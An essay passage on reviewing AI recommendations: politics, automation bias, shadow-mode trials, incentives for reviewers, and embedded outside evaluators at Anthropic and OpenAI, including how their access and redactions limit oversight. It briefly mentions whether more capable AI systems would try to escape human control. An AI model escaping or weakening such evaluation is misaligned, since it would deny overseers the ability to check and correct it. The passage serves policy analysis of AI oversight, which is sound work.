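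This would be good evidence of politics but not proof. Recommendations that take away staff or budgets also tend to be bigger and harder to judge, so a reviewer with no stake might do badly on them too. The company could check by sending some of the same recommendations to a manager in another department who would lose nothing. If that manager is much better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, difficulty isn't the explanation.

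The split also requires grading far more recommendations than the overall figure does. The original sample of 200 would contain about 87 recommendations that go against the reviewer's interests, and only about 17 of these would be wrong. With so few wrong ones, a measured ratio of 1.00 could reflect a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9. A company that cares about this question should grade extra recommendations that threaten somebody's interests, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

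### What reviewers see and write down

If reviewers distrust advice because it comes from a machine, the company could stop telling them where it comes from. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests this might work. People repeatedly played a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers told some players the truth about this and misled others. Bots were better than people at getting players to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers told players their partner was a bot.

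Cooperating in a game is different from approving a reorganization, and hiding the source doesn't remove a reviewer's other interests. The head of sales would lose six analysts whoever had the idea. Reviewers also need to know that advice comes from an AI system to watch for the mistakes such systems make, so concealment fits badly with Article 14. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers the source only after they have written down a first opinion of the proposal. The company can then count how many change their minds to see how much the source matters to them.

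Requiring reviewers to record a reason for each override seems harmless and can expose bad reasons. If the head of sales writes that her team catches errors that finance misses, someone can look for those errors. A menu of stock phrases is much less useful, as the doctors who chose "Will monitor" showed.

But a rule like this also makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Yasseri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that assigns work to staff. If its suggestions become the default and employees have to justify overriding them, the system gains influence without becoming more accurate. Suppose the extra paperwork led reviewers in the audited company to drop half of their overrides, regardless of merit. They would then accept 81.5% of correct advice and 73.7% of wrong advice, and their likelihood ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.11. They would make more right decisions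 in total (710 instead of 610) because the AI system is usually right. But they would also accept 50 more wrong recommendations, and if a few of those were dangerous, the harm might far outweigh the benefit. Asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their acceptances too would make the burden more even.

### What reviewers stand to lose

The most direct remedy for politics is to give the decision to someone with nothing to gain or lose from it. For example, the head of sales would explain what her team does, and an executive from another division would decide. This should help most with recommendations like those in the first row of the split table, where the usual reviewers couldn't tell which were correct.

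Reviewers without a stake in the outcome often know less about the subject, and they may also be less disinterested than they look. A logistics executive who expects the head of sales to review a warehouse plan next month has a reason to go easy on her now. Choosing reviewers at random from several divisions would make such trades harder, though some of them would know very little about sales reports.

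Compensation leaves the decision with the people who know the work and offsets what they would lose from it. Suppose the head of sales would consider losing her team as bad as losing $20,000. If the company promised to pay her $20,000 if the closure went ahead, she would have no selfish reason to prefer either outcome. But the company can only guess how much she would lose. If her loss is really $5,000, she gains $15,000 by agreeing to the closure, even if she knows it is a mistake.

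Protecting her is therefore safer than paying her to agree. The company could guarantee her grade and salary for two years whatever it decides about the team. The bonuses in Sialkot avoided the same problem because workers earned them by showing the owner that they could use the die, whether or not he then adopted it. Compensating managers for lost staff gives them a reason to hire staff they don't need, so the company should base the compensation on the team's size before anyone proposed the change.

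### Appeals for rejected safety advice

An appeal would have helped before the Challenger launch, because the people who approved it never heard that the engineers objected. An appeal should take the original warning, in the words of whoever raised it, to someone above or outside the group that rejected it. If the managers who rejected the warning summarize it instead, the appeal may fail for the same reason the warning did.

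Appeals cause more needless delays when there are more false alarms. Suppose the AI system at the company with 100 heater models recommends delaying the ten faulty ones and 40 sound ones. Reviewers accept 30% of these recommendations, so seven faulty models would go on sale. If an appeals panel hears every rejected warning, and upholds 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones, only about three faulty models go on sale, but about six more sound ones are delayed. That is probably worth it if the faults could cause fires, but it wouldn't be if the heaters were merely the wrong colour.

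An AI system risks nothing by appealing every rejection, so the panel could soon have too much to read. The company might limit appeals to severe hazards and have the panel review a random sample of the other rejections. Employees who appeal do take a risk, because their manager may hold it against them. Sending severe warnings to the panel automatically would spare employees from deciding whether to go over their manager's head.

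### Trial runs in shadow mode

A company can first run an AI system in shadow mode, recording its recommendations without showing them to the staff who make the decisions. Staff can't reject advice they haven't seen, so the company gets a list of recommendations that politics hasn't yet filtered. A panel can grade them, and the company can drop a poor system before anyone has staked a reputation on it. The company can also check how often staff made the same decision without the system's advice, since otherwise it can easily give the system credit for decisions that the advice didn't change.

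Shadow mode can't show how reviewers will respond to recommendations, because they don't see them. It also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, since the company won't find out how the unseen advice would have turned out.

The more serious objection is that hidden advice might have prevented harm. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, shadow mode hid red alerts about a patient with chest pain who later died. Once a medical system's warnings had proved reliable, continuing to hide them for long would be hard to defend. One answer is to let someone outside the clinic see the most severe alerts during the trial and step in when a patient is in danger. This spoils the comparison for those cases, but there should be few of them.

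### Why companies shouldn't reward adherence

A company that has paid for a good AI system may want managers to see how often each employee follows it. This can backfire, since freelancers in Almog's study followed good advice less when an evaluator could see them doing so. If employees instead learn that their superiors approve of adherence, they follow the system even when they have good reason not to. In both cases, employees respond to what their superiors will think of their adherence rate rather than to whether a particular recommendation is right.

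Paying reviewers to accept recommendations makes automation bias almost inevitable. Suppose a reviewer earns $10 for every recommendation she accepts, and a proper check takes $1 worth of her time. Checking can only give her a reason to reject the advice and lose the $10, so she never checks. Penda's rankings gave clinicians a similar incentive to clear alerts.

Rewarding correct decisions is better, but it doesn't always work either. Suppose the reviewer earns $10 for each correct decision, and checking makes her right 95% of the time but takes $1 worth of her time. If the AI system is right 81% of the time, she nets $8.10 on average by accepting everything and $8.50 by checking. If the system improves to 92%, accepting everything earns her $9.20, so she stops checking. Automation bias can be a sensible response to a good system, at least for someone who doesn't suffer from its rare mistakes.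 The company could pay more for catching mistakes, including planted ones, or ask for careful checks only where a mistake would be expensive.

Some experimental evidence supports holding people responsible for accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid. Managers could use audit results to hold reviewers accountable in this way, without tracking how often each one agrees with the machine.

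### Outside reviewers at AI developers

Embedded evaluators combine several of these ideas. They are outside researchers who work inside an AI company and publish what they find about its safety, and they are meant to review without a stake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

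OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire's work is the least like an outside review. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and its role looks a lot like contract work.

The companies can't simply suppress a report they dislike. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of this work publicly essential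 to the deal. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot.

| Evaluator | What it can publish | What the company can keep out | What it can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Its conclusions, with no company veto | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
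| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A report under its own editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

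OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* already provides for warning developers early about such flaws. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company has underestimated a risk, because attackers gain nothing from knowing that and the company might release the model in the meantime.

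Redactions can make a report hard to verify even when its conclusions are published. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

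Anthropic's reason may be genuine, but outsiders have to take it on trust. This is harder because experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no established way to tell whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop from judgements whose basis nobody else can see.

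Access limits what evaluators can discover. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

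These rules help protect trade secrets, but they also give OpenAI some control over which problems its assessors hear about. An employee with something unwelcome to report may not want to be the subject of a request for permission.

Evaluators also have something to lose. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes OpenAI will grant it broader access in early 2027. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism to get invited back. METR's record is mildly reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this unwelcome assessment even though its staff depended on Anthropic for access.

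After that, somebody inside the company has to act. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. METR could publish its objection but couldn't rewrite the report. Transluce has a stronger route for complaints than most employees do. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, its members will at least know what the reviewers found, though they could still do nothing.

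Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. If evaluators also published the changes they recommended and what the company did about each one, outsiders could begin to audit the company's response in the same way as the 1,000 recommendations above.
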